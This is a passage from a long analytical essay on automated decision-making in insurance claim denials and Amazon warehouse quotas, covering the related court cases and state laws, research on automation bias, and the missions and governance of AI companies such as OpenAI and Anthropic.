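In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, on how the largest Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for such care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities in 2022 was about nine times the 2019 rate. *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, cites the investigation as confirming that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

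That large change came after the tool arrived, but it does not show how much the tool contributed. The figures include no full year before July 2019, when naviHealth started work for UnitedHealthcare. Many insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, which may have made 2020 look unusually generous. UnitedHealthcare was also automating other parts of its reviews in these years.

Another mismatch is that the Senate figures cover prior authorisation, meaning requests to begin care, while the 1 percent goal was about how long a stay lasts once it has begun. UnitedHealth says its medical directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse a prior authorisation, and that coordinators have not used it in those reviews since May 2023. Coordinators may still have used it before then, in the years the Senate figures cover. Records of continuing stays from before and after 2019 would be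 better evidence, and the plaintiffs have been trying to get them.

### Why 90 percent is not an error rate

The complaint, as quoted in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026), alleges that nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". The plaintiffs base this figure on appeals, alleging that patients who appeal a denied claim win more than 90 percent of the time.

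However, only about 0.2 percent of people appeal a denial, according to Potter's account of the complaint. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with the other 9,980 never reviewed. On these numbers alone, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere between 0.18 percent and nearly 100 percent.

The people who appeal are also not typical. Someone with a strong case, full medical records and a determined relative is more likely to try, so the appealed denials may well be wrong more often than the rest. The bias could run the other way for the frailest patients, who may have had the best claim to more care but been least able to appeal. A reversal also does not show that the forecast was wrong, because the facility may have sent in records that the insurer had not seen, or the patient may have got worse.

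UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation and, in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), objects that part of it seems to rest on data from the whole market. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers as a whole refused 3.2 million of nearly 50 million prior-authorisation requests in 2023. Patients appealed only about 12 percent of the refusals, and more than 80 percent of those appeals succeeded. If those appeals were decided correctly, at least about one refusal in eleven was a mistake.

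Appeals can correct decisions for the patients who make them, but they are too rare to put much pressure on whoever sets the target. At an appeal rate of 12 percent, an insurer would keep the savings from 88 percent of its refusals even if every appeal succeeded.

### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families of Lokken and another patient sued in November 2023, and more plaintiffs joined later. They want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict.

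The plaintiffs brought seven claims under state law, including insurance bad faith, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five. He explained in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the Medicare Act overrides state law on Medicare Advantage plans, except for state rules on licensing and solvency. The two remaining claims were that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with members and that it had violated the implied duty of good faith, which forbids one side from depriving the other of what a contract promises.

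Those two claims survived because UnitedHealthcare stated in its policies that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions on the care members receive. The court can determine whether UnitedHealthcare kept that promise from the insurance documents and the facts about who decided, without a state standard for how much care is reasonable.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from finishing Medicare's four levels of appeal, which patients must normally do before they sue. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth sent a new denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got close to the last level, so that no case could reach a court. UnitedHealth denies these allegations, but a judge has to take them as true at this point in a lawsuit.

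The promise is a narrow basis for the case. The plaintiffs may lose if physicians made every denial, even if a length-of-stay target influenced which cases reached those physicians and when. The court has not agreed to decide whether 19 days were enough for a 91-year-old man with a broken leg and ankle.

UnitedHealth holds most of the evidence about how it used the forecast. On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered it to hand much of this over. The order covers:

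- policies and training for nursing-facility claims, going back to January 2017
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted from it, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions
- the savings that UnitedHealth expected on care after hospital, and its purchase of naviHealth for that purpose
- pay, performance reviews and disciplinary records of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on such care
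- the work and membership of the company's internal AI Review Board

UnitedHealth had argued that maximising profit is normal business and cannot prove bad faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota still ordered it to disclose the projected savings, but refused the plaintiffs' requests for the company's overall revenue and profits and for the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict. The plaintiffs may therefore learn what managers wanted from the program and how they rewarded staff, but cannot check whether engineers trained it on stays that naviHealth had cut short. Kasy includes both a system's objective and its data among the things citizens would need to know about, and the court ordered disclosure only about the objective.

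The material UnitedHealth was ordered to produce will not be publicly available, according to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. UnitedHealth initially had 21 days to produce it. The court extended the deadline to 29 April, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reported, and then allowed a little more time in May.

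The plaintiffs' main theory of damages for the whole group is that members overpaid, because they paid for insurance in which clinicians made the decisions and got something worth less. On 10 August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts do not second-guess a price that a regulator has approved. The bids that insurers submit to the government determine Medicare Advantage premiums, so the doctrine could defeat any claim that the premium was too high.

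The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier, that UnitedHealth had known about the overpayment theory since 2023, and that after telling the plaintiffs it would raise the defence, it had waited almost three months to do so. The plaintiffs also said they would need to find out what the company had told regulators. Elkins allowed the defence after a 41-minute hearing on 1 September, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026), and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to submit their expert evidence.

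The defence matters for the size of the case because every member could have overpaid premiums, while the harm from a denial differs from patient to patient. UnitedHealth argues that these differences rule out a class action, and its answer of 4 September noted that the court had not certified a class. The latest major filing that Georgetown Law had listed by mid-October was a scheduling order of 18 September. Nearly three years after the families sued, no court had decided whether nH Predict replaced anyone's judgment.

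### Federal and state rules

A rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, took effect in 2024 and requires Medicare Advantage insurers to apply traditional Medicare's coverage criteria and consider each patient's circumstances. In guidance that February, CMS said insurers may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone. Someone must first reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer qualifies. The named plaintiffs' denials date from 2022 to March 2024, and most came before the rule took effect.

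The guidance limits the grounds for a denial, but it does not stop an insurer from comparing the average stay of each coordinator's patients with the forecast, or from raising any gap in the coordinator's performance review. CMS proposed further safeguards on AI in Medicare Advantage in late 2024, then left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

Several states have passed laws of their own. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed clinician to make any denial based on medical necessity, and forbids insurers to let an AI tool rely only on data about groups of patients. In 2025, Texas barred automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each one individually. But the same clause of the Medicare Act that removed five of the Lokken plaintiffs' claims generally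 prevents these laws from applying to Medicare Advantage, so they mainly protect people with other private insurance.

All these rules depend on the clinician actually reviewing a decision before signing it. Potter describes a separate lawsuit against the insurer Cigna, alleging that a system called PxDx let its doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. A physician nominally approved each of those denials. Human review of automated dismissals at work may be just as superficial.

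### WISeR: a fee for averted spending

CMS has begun paying technology companies to review care in traditional Medicare, where patients rarely needed advance approval. Potter reports that in 2023 traditional Medicare handled about one advance-approval review for every hundred members, compared with nearly two for every member of a private plan. The new programme, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), started in January 2026 and is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

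WISeR covers a short list of planned treatments that CMS considers prone to overuse or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can ask for approval beforehand, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. The companies use AI and other software to sort the requests. They earn a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their performance on quality measures.

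This ties money to refusals more openly than UnitedHealth's reported goal does. If the share is 10 percent and a treatment costs $8,000, the reviewer earns $800 before adjustments for a refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. If the patient later needs more expensive care because of the refusal, Medicare pays for it, whereas a Medicare Advantage insurer would have to cover that care itself.

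CMS defends the programme by arguing that needless treatment harms patients as well as taxpayers. It cites an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no clinical benefit. Only licensed clinicians can refuse a request, the coverage criteria stay the same, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. CMS excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk, so a WISeR patient usually has time to contest a refusal, unlike someone in a nursing facility whose coverage ends in two days.

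These are real protections, and for a treatment that is mostly waste, even a reviewer biased toward refusal could do more good than harm. CMS cannot tell from savings alone whether that has happened, because a wrong refusal saves as much money as a right one. It could find out by having independent physicians check a random sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed. The same test would give a true error rate for the denials in the Lokken case.

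## Amazon's warehouse quotas and the laws on automated management

Amazon has over 740,000 workers in more than 1,000 warehouses in the United States, and software measures how fast many of them work. The more items each worker handles in an hour, the fewer paid hours Amazon needs for each order.

A worker dismissed from an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to organise. In a September 2018 letter to the board, quoted by the NZ Herald, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracks each worker's productivity and generates warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Workers received a termination notice after two final written warnings, or six written warnings in total, within 12 months. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reported that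 Amazon had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the warehouse for inefficiency in roughly a year, about a tenth of the workforce there.

*How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made the letter public and noted Amazon's reply that supervisors can override the process. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company said its outside lawyer had been wrong about the software's ability to fire people. Managers could cancel a warning if a worker gave a good reason for being away from a station. In both accounts, the software starts the process and a manager has to step in to stop it.

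### What the scanners measure

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) gives the most detailed description of the current system. The majority staff of the Senate's health and labour committee (HELP), under Senator Bernie Sanders, wrote it after 135 interviews with workers.

A worker's rate is the number of items handled per hour. Workers in warehouses with robots described expected rates of up to 450 for pickers, who take items from shelves that robots bring them, and 600 for people who feed small packages into a sealing machine. At 600, a worker repeats the same movements every six seconds, or 5,400 times in a shift with nine working hours. The software also averages the time between scans and counts idle time, when a worker is logged off or inactive without a reason Amazon accepts.

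Each week Amazon compares workers who do the same job at the same site. It may discipline the slowest five percent, and repeated discipline ends in dismissal, although the company told the committee that this is rare. In 2020, a worker's rate also had to be no more than half the expected rate before Amazon could discipline them. Reuters' *Behind Amazon’s 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) indicates how many notices a single site can issue, using records that Amazon disclosed in a dispute over another dismissal.

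Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. It bases its expectations on what a site's team is achieving in a given week, so the vast majority of workers already meet them. But the expectations change with the team's pace. If pickers who average 300 items an hour all speed up to 330, the expected rate rises too, and there is still a slowest five percent.

### Project Soteria and Project Elderwand

Early in the pandemic, Amazon's injury rate fell 40 percent below its 2019 level. To find out why, the company started Project Soteria, an internal study that examined 42 possible causes using 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees. In March 2020, Amazon had stopped disciplining people for working slowly and begun allowing unlimited unpaid time off, which lasted until May. Soteria's analysts concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. At some sites, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first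 written warning about speed.

The analysts asked to keep the pause in discipline and to give workers more time off. Amazon's leaders refused and asked for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity". In its next report, the team looked for the highest rates that would keep the likelihood of injury below a threshold. This changed injuries from the quantity to minimise into a constraint, like the 10 percent limit on unresolved contacts in the customer-service example. The team calculated that pickers could go from 282 to 341 items an hour without an increase in injuries, but only if Amazon also filled every post, raised unpaid time off more than sixfold and issued many more warnings. The committee found no sign that Amazon adopted this plan.

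Two later proposals would have changed the work itself. In a 2021 trial of job rotation at a Washington warehouse, pickers spent at least a quarter of their shift on another job, and their muscle and joint injuries fell by half. Their picking rate first dropped from 300 to 260 an hour but ended above 300. Amazon says it uses some form of job rotation but gave the committee no evidence that it had made this programme permanent. Soteria's analysts also proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each robot brought a new shelf.

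Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check that proposal. Core AI found that workers with higher rates had fewer injuries, and suggested that slower workers might be more prone to injury because of "frailty". But its report acknowledged that some of the slower workers may have been slow because they were already hurt, since the team could not follow individuals over time. The team also lacked data on the rates managers expected. Amazon dropped the pilot of slower robots on Core AI's advice and instead tested more frequent safety meetings for new workers, which it says reduced injuries.

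Another study, Project Elderwand, estimated how many items a person could pick in a ten-hour shift before the risk of back injury became too high. Its limit was 1,940, or about 216 an hour after breaks, while the average picker handled 2,398. The team estimated that enforcing the limit would reduce the risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1 percent. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the team seems to have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. But Elderwand also found that each extra 100 items raised injury risk by 0.7 to 0.9 percent, which would imply a reduction of only about 3 or 4 percent. The limit may still be worth having, but the 19.1 percent estimate is doubtful.

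Elderwand proposed using software to make pickers take breaks when they worked too fast. Amazon dropped the idea after a small trial, saying the software could not enforce the limit. The committee pointed out that Amazon could also have lowered the expected rate.

Amazon calls Soteria unsound and says it never used the study. The company reports that between 2019 and 2023, as deliveries got faster, its recordable injury rate fell by 28 percent and the rate of injuries that kept people off work for a day or more fell by 75 percent. Washington State had cited Amazon for a hazardous pace of work, but after six weeks of testimony a judge found that the state had not proved the hazard and threw out the citations.

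The ruling is serious evidence on Amazon's side. The injury trend is weaker evidence, because Amazon says it sped up deliveries by moving goods closer to customers, not by pushing workers harder. If so, the trend is little help in judging what happens when people work faster. The Soteria study also has problems, since the pandemic changed many things at once and an Amazon economist testified that the study had not controlled for them properly. The pilot of slower robots could have given a better answer than either team's statistics.

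Even so, Amazon's leaders cited productivity when they rejected the first recommendations in 2020, according to the documents. The criticism of Soteria's methods came two years later. In October 2020 the company also limited discipline for speed to the slowest three percent, as Soteria had proposed, which is hard to reconcile with never having used Soteria. It later went back to five percent.

### Robots and the people Amazon would not need to hire

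Besides setting rates for how hard people work, Amazon can also aim to need fewer workers. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from the company's automation team. According to *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots* (Nusca, 2025), robots could let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. *Amazon’s layoffs and leaked AI plans beg the question* (Del Rey, 2025) gives the longer-term figures as about 75 percent of operations automated and some 600,000 future jobs that Amazon would not need to fill.

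A warehouse that must pick 30,000 items an hour needs 100 pickers if each picks 300. If managers raise the rate to 333, it needs about 90, and the faster work can injure them. If robots take over 40 percent of the picks and the rate stays at 300, it needs 60. Both changes reduce paid hours per item, but the robots do so without making anyone work faster. They affect people whom Amazon never hires, who therefore have no quota to complain about or dismissal to contest.

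In practice the two targets can overlap. Robots spare workers miles of walking, but Del Rey notes that they have at times led to higher rates for those who pick and stow. IT之家's *亚马逊“机器人员工”数量突破100万台，人类员工数量超150万人* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a study in the journal ILR Review that found 40 percent fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its traditional ones, but 77 percent more minor injuries of the kind that repetitive work causes. Machines that also did the repetitive work might reduce both kinds of injury, which is a real argument for needing fewer people.

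Amazon told the Times that the documents gave only one team's view. Its chief robotics technologist, Tye Brady, had earlier told Del Rey that a warehouse with 1,000 employees "could have a thousand or more" as robots spread, because more orders would create more exceptions for people to handle and more machines to repair. Plans for robots can also fail. Amazon introduced Blue Jay, a system of robotic arms, in October 2025 and had stopped using it by February 2026, according to an update to Greenawalt (2025), *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*. Hale (2026), in *Amazon is planning its biggest-ever hiring plan for Christmas 2026 workers*, reports that the company announced its largest seasonal hiring yet for Christmas 2026. Those jobs are temporary, though. The documents also compare future hiring with what Amazon would need without the robots,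 so total employment could grow even if the plan succeeds.

### State laws on quotas and dismissals

California's Assembly Bill 701, in force since 2022, and New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, in force since 2023, deal with the first kind of target. Both require large warehouse employers to tell workers in writing what each quota is and how they could be disciplined for missing it. Employers may not set a quota that keeps people from taking meal or rest breaks or using the bathroom. Workers can also ask for data on their own speed. Neither law sets a maximum rate, so an employer could disclose a rate well above Elderwand's 216 items an hour and still comply, as long as people could take their breaks and use the bathroom.

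Amazon and the regulators disagree about what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's labor commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon contested the fine, again saying that it had no fixed quotas. If the company compares workers with one another and adjusts its expectations every week, it may have no single number to put in a notice, even though workers can be fired for being too slow.

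California's legislature then passed *SB 7* (2025), which would have regulated automated decision systems at work, including programs that score workers or recommend decisions about them. The bill would have required employers to tell both employees and job applicants when they used such systems. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that it required notices even from businesses using harmless tools and did not focus on misuse.

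Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, returned with a narrower bill, SB 947, sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) has the final text. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a person must review and corroborate the decision, and the employer must notify the worker and give them access to the data, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. McNerney's office called it the first such law in the country in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026).

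SB 947 would forbid the process that Amazon's lawyer described in 2018. It would probably allow the process that Amazon says it has, in which a manager can intervene, if the manager actually checked each case. The employer would still choose the rate, and workers would not get the say over monitoring technology that works councils have in Germany. Because SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, it would not limit a plan to hire fewer people.

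Employers object to the cost and complexity of these laws. Two firms that advise employers have raised similar concerns, with CDF Labor Law noting that SB 947 adds to California's existing regulations and Fisher Phillips giving a similar warning about SB 7. Amazon argues that, like any business, it is entitled to expect a certain level of performance. Employers can also argue that software applies a rule to everyone alike, whereas a supervisor may have favourites. The Senate committee's evidence gives this some support. One low-level manager said management could spare workers from dismissal when a warehouse was short of staff, and the committee worried that such discretion could allow discrimination or retaliation.

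### Whether a human check changes the decision

Another objection to laws like SB 947 is that a reviewer who sees only the machine's numbers will approve whatever it recommends. Research on automated advice suggests that this can happen even when the reviewer sees more than the numbers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast X-rays alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced rated about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced rated fewer than half correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

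Reviewers did better in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, which examined a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made a program show staff some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They also had the caller's allegations and the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense.

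An Amazon manager can get information that the software lacks by asking the worker what happened. But managers have reasons to give the numbers more weight than the worker's explanation. Low-level managers told the Senate committee that they had to speak to their slowest workers every shift, and one said that her superiors judged her by the results. Discipline also varies with the company's need for staff. Amazon pauses non-automated warnings during the holiday peak, and its chart for 2019 shows that warnings about speed fell from mid-August until the end of the year, then rose sharply in January.

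A manager's review of the system's count can change little. In one record from December 2023, the system had counted 48 minutes of idle time for a worker in a million-square-foot warehouse in Washington State. When a manager asked about it, the worker said he had needed the bathroom several times. The manager excused 14 minutes for those trips, including the walk there and back, and gave him a written warning for the other 34.

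## AI companies that aim to outperform people at paid work

Amazon's automation plans cover its own warehouses. OpenAI set out a much wider ambition in its 2018 charter, a short statement of its principles. OpenAI wrote that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

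### What the definition counts

The definition describes the technology, and the mission adds that everyone should gain from it. Researchers can roughly measure whether software meets the definition by giving it and people the same paid tasks and counting how often the software does better, as some tests of AI models now do. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether all of humanity benefits.

The words "highly autonomous" exclude tools that help people do their work. An AI tool that let a nurse look after twice as many patients equally well would be very valuable, but it would not be AGI under this definition, because the nurse would still be doing the work. The words "economically valuable" favour paid work, so it is unclear whether caring for a parent at home counts. "Most" is also vague, because it could refer to the number of tasks or to the wages they earn. If software outperformed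 people at 60 percent of paid tasks, but those tasks earned only 40 percent of all wages, it would meet the definition by the first measure but not the second. The definition also leaves out what happens to the people whom the software outperforms.

Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power" and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

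The company has since described its goal differently. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Altman (2026), kept the mission but included neither a definition of AGI nor the promise to stop competing. He wrote that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should settle key decisions about AI, but did not describe such a process. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) interpreted the change as a move away from AGI and towards questions of power. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI expects a key long-term role for people to be "deciding what is worth doing", which executives are already paid to do but warehouse pickers are not.

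Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Anthropic's is a safe transition through transformative AI. Neither mission compares AI with human workers, but both companies sell models that can do paid work, so the wording is a poor guide to their effect on jobs. Replacing workers is a possible result of their missions, but it is the explicit aim of Mechanize, a start-up that builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and seeks the full automation of the economy.

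### Who can change a mission

A chief executive can publish new principles on a website, as Altman did, but changing the purpose in a company's legal documents takes more people. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations, a legal form for companies that pursue a public purpose as well as profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. That benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good.

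People who lose their jobs to Anthropic's models could plausibly count among those the company materially affects. But the law does not set how much each interest counts. In terms of Kasy's welfare formula, the directors choose the weights, and they could give very little weight to a displaced worker's loss.

Changing the stated benefit normally requires approval from the board and then a majority of stockholders' votes, so investors can influence this decision only if they hold enough votes or can choose directors. Google DeepMind has no such legal purpose of its own. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary corporation whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half of the votes.

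### OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn. The cap for the earliest investors was 100 times their money. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which could have been an enormous sum if the company built systems that outperform people at most paid work.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is registered, and California, where it is based. These officials can go to court to protect a charity's assets and purpose. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, had argued that OpenAI might never get their approval and asked a federal court to step in. The court refused,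 as OpenAI (2026) recounted in a filing.

OpenAI completed a different restructuring in October 2025, after accepting conditions from both attorneys general. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns. A Foundation committee can stop the company from releasing a model. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance, and it promised California it would stay in the state.

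These conditions give the mission legal force on safety, but they do not address jobs or wages. The Foundation also had little independence at first, because all but one of its directors sat on the company's board. Investors' returns are no longer capped. The Foundation received about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest.

Musk's lawsuit could have tested whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. He claimed its leaders had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman off the board and an end to the company's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* reports that OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk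 sued because he could not control it alone.

In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had acted unfairly by hiring away its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

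Musk said he would appeal. His companies are also suing OpenAI in an antitrust case due for trial in Texas in March 2027, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (凤凰网, 2026). That case is about competition between chatbots, so it is unlikely to settle what OpenAI owes the public.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its founders added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the Trust as a way to commit the company to safety while letting investors make a profit. The Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial stake in the company.

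The founders had no extra votes of their own until they prepared to sell shares to the public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the purpose was to help insulate them from outside shareholders. There are now five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general stockholder votes |
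| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general stockholder votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost nothing |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of most directors |

Anthropic's founders can outvote every public investor combined. If most founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). It lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

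Outsiders disagree about how strong the Trust is. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post written before the new share classes took effect, loops (2026) found nothing in the company's certificate that let other shareholders override the Trust, but noted that the trust agreement was not public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the later filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can check the founders only while the employees side with it. Anthropic's employees have some power in this arrangement, but people elsewhere whose work its models take over have none.

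### What a stock market listing changes

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each and expected to keep about $117 billion from that sale and a private sale alongside it. OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion by the time of Musk's trial, was also moving towards a listing.

A stock market listing gives a company new owners who can sell at any time, and managers who hold stock see its price every day. Listing also forces disclosure, which is how the public learned the details of Anthropic's voting structure. The founders' share protects them from a shareholder revolt, but not from a falling stock price or the loss of customers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's public benefit duty.

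That duty could matter most in a takeover. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis cites Twitter's sale to Musk. Musk offered so much more than advisers thought Twitter was worth that its directors could hardly refuse, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also weigh the effect on the public. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, expects the test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive.

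Listing also lets smaller stockholders sue. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests, and together they must own at least 2 percent of the company. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less. Lichtenberg's figures imply that Anthropic has about 17 billion shares, so 2 percent would cost roughly $28 billion at the offer price. Now that the company is listed, stockholders need only $2 million of shares between them, or about 24,000 shares at that price.

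A union pension fund could afford the stake needed to sue, but it would be suing as an owner. Neither a customer-service agent who lost her job to Claude nor a member of the public could bring the case, although the directors are supposed to consider people like them. Even an eligible stockholder would be unlikely to win, because the law protects directors' informed, disinterested decisions unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve them.

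Under charity law, attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf, and ordinary citizens generally cannot. Elon Musk sued OpenAI as an early donor. Workers can sue over a broken employment contract or a breach of labour law, but those claims do not let them challenge the charity's mission.

### The argument that full automation is inevitable

Mechanize's founders argue in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that AI agents will replace human workers entirely whatever anyone decides now, and that people can only hasten this or wait for others to do it. If they are right that nobody can change where the technology is heading, better rules on who may sue would matter little.

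Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that several people made independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each developed a jet engine in the 1930s. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and bureaucracies. They conclude that technologies appear once the conditions for them exist, in roughly the same order everywhere.

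In *Technocalvinism*, Drago disputes this point by point. He co-founded Workshop Labs, a start-up that builds AI to serve individual users, so both sides are defending their own products. His best example is the wheel, which the Aztecs put on toys but did not use for transport. Romans made exceptionally durable concrete, and later builders lost the method for nearly two thousand years. People can evidently know about a useful technology and not use it. Drago says that if Barnett and colleagues reply that everyone got the wheel in the end, then no evidence could count against them.

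A list of repeated inventions also omits what people could have built but didn't, so it cannot show that technology could have developed in only one way. It is better evidence about inventions that many capable teams are pursuing at once. AI is clearly one of those, and other companies would continue the work if Mechanize closed.

The second premise is that societies can give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. Barnett and colleagues argue that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, but that several built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. They treat the worldwide absence of human cloning as too recent to prove much. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though many others could have built them. Governments failed to prevent nuclear weapons but still did much to limit their spread.

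Drago's counterexample is renewable energy, which governments subsidised before it could compete and which became cheaper as production grew. Solar panels and coal plants both supply electricity, so buyers could switch without giving anything up. The comparison therefore supports him only if augmentation can provide most of what employers want from automation.

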